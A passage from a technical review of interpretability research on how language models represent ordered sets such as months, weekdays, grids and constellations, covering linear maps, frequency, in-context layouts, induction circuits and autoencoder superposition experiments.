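Linear maps capture some relations much better than others. Merullo and colleagues cite Hernandez and colleagues (2024), who found that linear maps captured over 80% of the links from countries to their largest cities but under 30% of those from stars to their constellations. In OLMo 7B, the star relation had a causality score of 44%, and its pairs had co-occurred only about 21 times on average. The model still named the right constellation 84% of the time after seeing five examples, so it must have some way of retrieving these facts that a single linear map does not capture.

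Frequency predicts much less about individual facts. The researchers trained a second model to estimate how often terms had appeared in the training text, using the quality of the maps and the language model's confidence in its answers. Its estimates for the second term of a fact were within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time, but its estimates for co-occurrences were barely better than always guessing the average. It estimated 974,550 mentions of the constellation Boötes, when the true count was 2,817. For eight common-sense relations, such as fruits and their outside colours, the correlation between co-occurrence and causality fell to 0.42.

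Merullo and colleagues did not train models on altered text, which they say would cost too much, and they make no causal claim. Relations that people mention often may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as how consistently people phrase them.

### A linear map can be a lookup table

A good linear map between two sets does not mean that either set has a shared layout. Suppose a model stores the four English seasons as unrelated vectors s₁ to s₄, each of length 1 and all at right angles, and their French names as unrelated vectors o₁ to o₄. The map

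W = o₁s₁ᵀ + o₂s₂ᵀ + o₃s₃ᵀ + o₄s₄ᵀ

sends every season to its translation. This is Noroozizadeh and colleagues' associative memory, with one fact in each term of the sum.

A map built from eight examples could work on other members even if the model had not learned anything general. The researchers build the map from the model's rates of change, which are the same everywhere in a linear table. Measuring them at a single season would therefore recover the whole table, including the facts about the other three seasons.

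A set can have a clear layout without a linear map to another set. The months could form a perfect ring, but their birthstones follow no order, and no linear map can turn twelve points in a plane into twelve unrelated stones. Constellations may be a real example. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found them arranged on a sphere in six large models, while the linear map from stars to constellations was poor in a different model, OLMo 7B. Because the models differ, the comparison is only suggestive.

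The frequency thresholds are therefore best treated as a guide to when a model has learned a relation in a simple form. Similar thresholds may or may not apply to the circle of months or the line of ordinal words.

### Giving familiar words a new order

A prompt can give a set a new order without retraining. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed sixteen unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", on an invented four-by-four grid. The prompt was a random walk over the grid, so each word was followed by one of its neighbours, and Llama 3.1 8B had to predict a valid next word. With a long enough walk, the average activations for the sixteen words formed the grid in their top two principal components.

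The researchers then repeated this with the days of the week, which already have an order. They shuffled the seven days around a ring and filled the prompt with pairs of days that were neighbours in the new order. At layer 21, the top two components still showed the calendar circle, while the third and fourth showed the new ring. The model's predictions changed more completely. They followed the calendar at first, but soon stopped, and eventually followed the new order.

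The model therefore kept the old order and added the new one. Plots of the largest components can be misleading, because here they showed an order that the model's answers no longer followed.

With only seven days, a second ring can also come from the faster waves in the theory for the months, which place the same members around further circles in different orders. For weekdays, the wave that goes round twice a week puts Monday next to Thursday and Friday. Of the 360 possible circular orders, 23 have no calendar neighbours side by side, and two of those match the faster waves exactly. If the new order happened to be one of those two, its ring could appear regardless of the prompt. However, Park and colleagues found that the third and fourth components matched the new order more closely as the prompt got longer, which a fixed wave would not explain.

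A further experiment tested whether the layouts of unrelated words affect the output. When a word's position in the top two components was changed to that of another word, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the second word 61% of the time for rings and 57% for grids, compared with 20% and 17% without the change. The positions clearly affect the output, but they do not fully determine it.

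### A layout as a by-product of copying

A model can do the grid task without a map of the grid. ICLR Blogposts' *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* attributes the results to a well-known copying mechanism made of two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads add information about each word to the word after it. Induction heads then find earlier appearances of the current word and predict the word that followed, which in a random walk is always a valid neighbour.

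Experiments that switched off attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B supported this explanation. Accuracy on the grid was normally about 90%. It fell to about 40% without the top 32 induction heads and to 30% without the top 32 previous-token heads, but stayed around 85% without 32 random heads. The grid remained intact without the induction heads but broke up without the previous-token heads.

The post then reproduced the grid without a language model by giving each of the sixteen words a random vector and adding to it the average of its neighbours' vectors. After just one round of this mixing, the grid appeared in the top two components.

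The algebra used for the months explains why mixing works so well. Adding to each member the average of its two neighbours on the ring multiplies a wave by 1 + cos θ, where θ is the wave's angle per step, so slow waves grow and fast ones shrink. If seven entries are unrelated, any plane holds 33% of their variation, but after one round of mixing the plane of the ring would hold about 81%.

The mixing account doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words, even though previous-token heads are active from the start of a prompt. It also leaves out that real heads transform the information they move instead of simply adding it.

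Two other studies argue that models do more than copy. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 2 27B on new five-word walks over a grid of 36 words. Showing the same walk earlier in the prompt made almost no difference to the model's predictions. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had learned the grid. But copying could also explain the result, because an induction circuit copies pairs of words, and the pairs in a new walk could have appeared many times elsewhere in the prompt.

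In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts that switched between walks on a grid and walks on a ring, using the same sixteen words. When a prompt contained equal amounts of each, the model's activations contained both layouts, in directions at right angles. The researchers argue that copying alone would have blended the two. They also replaced the final activation in a prompt about one layout with the one from a prompt about the other. In late layers, this switched the model's predictions almost entirely to the other layout, including for neighbours that had never appeared together in the receiving prompt.

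That last result is weaker than it looks, because those neighbours could have appeared together in the prompt that supplied the activation, so copying could explain it. The researchers' numerical measure of the ring also did not improve with context, going from 0.785 to 0.828, where lower is better. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a learned layout operate together, which is plausible but not yet well established.

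Models have trouble using these layouts for other tasks. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) followed each random walk with examples of a simple rule, such as replacing a word with the one two places below it on the grid. Four open models got at most about 40% of new cases right on a four-by-four grid. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some scored above 75%, so those models could follow the rule when they had the positions in a usable form.

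Even predicting the next word was harder when the walk was in the user's message and the answer was in the model's reply. The layouts were at least as good as before, but a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer. Lepori and colleagues call such layouts largely inert.

### Order without co-occurrence

Training experiments give clearer evidence that models can use an imposed order. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes a small network trained to output the direction of one US city from another, such as north-west. Each pair of the thousand cities appeared only once, so no two cities were linked by frequent co-occurrence. A probe trained on some of the cities' vectors predicted the coordinates of the others almost perfectly (R² of 0.98).

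The network also used this map. Its accuracy was 98% normally and 93% when the researchers kept only the directions that held the coordinates. When they removed those directions, accuracy fell to 22%, about what guessing among four possible answers would give.

According to the study, the circle of months reflects correlations in text, whereas the cities form a map because the task requires a calculation with their coordinates. A set that people never list in order could therefore still acquire a layout if predicting text often required comparing its members. This is consistent with Singh's small networks, which learned an invented ranking from comparisons between neighbours.

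### Twelve members and a shortage of dimensions

The size of a set may matter less than the number of dimensions a model has available to represent it. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* tested this with autoencoders, networks that compress their input with a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. The input consisted of twelve artificial features correlated in a cycle, so that neighbours tended to be active together, just as neighbouring months tend to appear together in text.

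If feature i has the value fᵢ and the direction wᵢ in the narrow layer, the network reconstructs it as

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

The sum covers all the other features, bᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum is interference because it lets one feature affect the reconstruction of another. The researchers varied the width of the narrow layer and found three arrangements.

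| Dimensions available | Arrangement of the twelve features |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | A circle in the correct order |
| 6 to 10 | Pairs pointing in opposite directions |
| 12 | All at right angles |

With very few dimensions, features must interfere with each other, so the best solution makes the interference helpful. If January is active, February probably is too, so giving them similar directions lets each help to reconstruct the other. With six dimensions, the twelve features can form six pairs that point in opposite directions. Activating one member of a pair then gives the other a negative value, which ReLU turns into zero. With twelve dimensions, every feature can have its own dimension, and the circle disappears even though the correlations in the data have not changed.

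The same study trained autoencoders on the 10,000 most common words in a large sample of Wikipedia, leaving out words such as "the". The months formed a circle in a layer with 1,000 dimensions. As the researchers widened the layer, the months lost their order before the Roman numerals from I to X did. If small sets were the first to get separate dimensions, size alone would predict the opposite, since there are ten numerals and twelve months.

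According to the study, such differences arise from how common the words are and how they correlate. Very common words each get their own dimension, while rarer ones, such as the surnames of the Beatles, are reconstructed using related words. If so, high frequency could weaken a shared layout. This need not conflict with the results on linear maps, since a map between two sets works even when every member has its own dimension.

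These results are hard to apply to a language model, which has thousands of dimensions but must represent far more than the twelve months. Groups of related words faded as the autoencoders got wider, but came back when training penalised large weights, as it does for many language models. The penalty encourages features to share dimensions because separate directions require larger weights in total. Reconstructing d features separately takes a total squared weight of about d, while projecting them onto m shared dimensions takes only m.

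These experiments changed the number of dimensions and kept the number of members fixed. Park and colleagues varied the number of members by using grids of different sizes in their prompts. The prompt length at which accuracy began to rise steeply grew as a power of the grid's size. But this comparison measured accuracy, not how well the activations matched the grid. Lepori and colleagues used lines and grids of both 16 and 25 words, though their main question was whether models could use the layouts.

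### Why comparing familiar sets cannot isolate a cause

The weekdays and months are few, common and ordered, so any of these properties could help explain why models represent them as circles. Separating the effects of the three would require comparing sets that differ in only one, and nobody has tested most of those sets.

| Members | In ordinary text | Order or positions | Example | Published test of the layout |
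|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Common | Yes | Weekdays, months | Yes |
| Few | Common | No fixed order | Continents | None found |
| Few | Less common | Yes | Zodiac signs, military ranks | None found |
| Many | Common | Yes | Whole numbers up to 999 | Yes |
| Many | Less common | Yes | Constellations and bright stars | Yes |

The last two rows show that a set does not have to be small to have a layout, and the last row suggests that its names do not have to be very common either. But constellations also appear in different kinds of text from months, and the models in which the sphere was found were much larger than most of those used for the months. Small sets are also harder to compare because they are more likely to appear in the right order by chance.

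Order and frequency are also hard to separate in principle, because a word embedding model can learn an order only from how often words appear together.

Order is the only one of the three predictors that researchers have varied to see how the layout changes, both in prompts and in the training of small networks. They have also varied set size in prompts, but mainly to study accuracy. The frequency thresholds come entirely from observing existing text.

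Experiments by Fu and colleagues show that frequency is not sufficient. When they swapped numbers between passages, each number remained as common as before, but its last digit became much harder to read.

The theory in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* predicts that the circle of months should stay the same, apart from noise, if every month became rarer in the training data by the same factor. A researcher could test this by deleting half of all mentions of the months at random before training. Each month would be half as common and pairs of months would appear together a quarter as often, but the number of pairs expected by chance would also fall to a quarter, so the normalised co-occurrence M* would not change. Random noise in a count of N is about √N, which is 3% of 1,000 co-occurrences but 22% of 21. If the circle weakened while the counts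 were still in the thousands, frequency would have an effect of its own that the theory leaves out.
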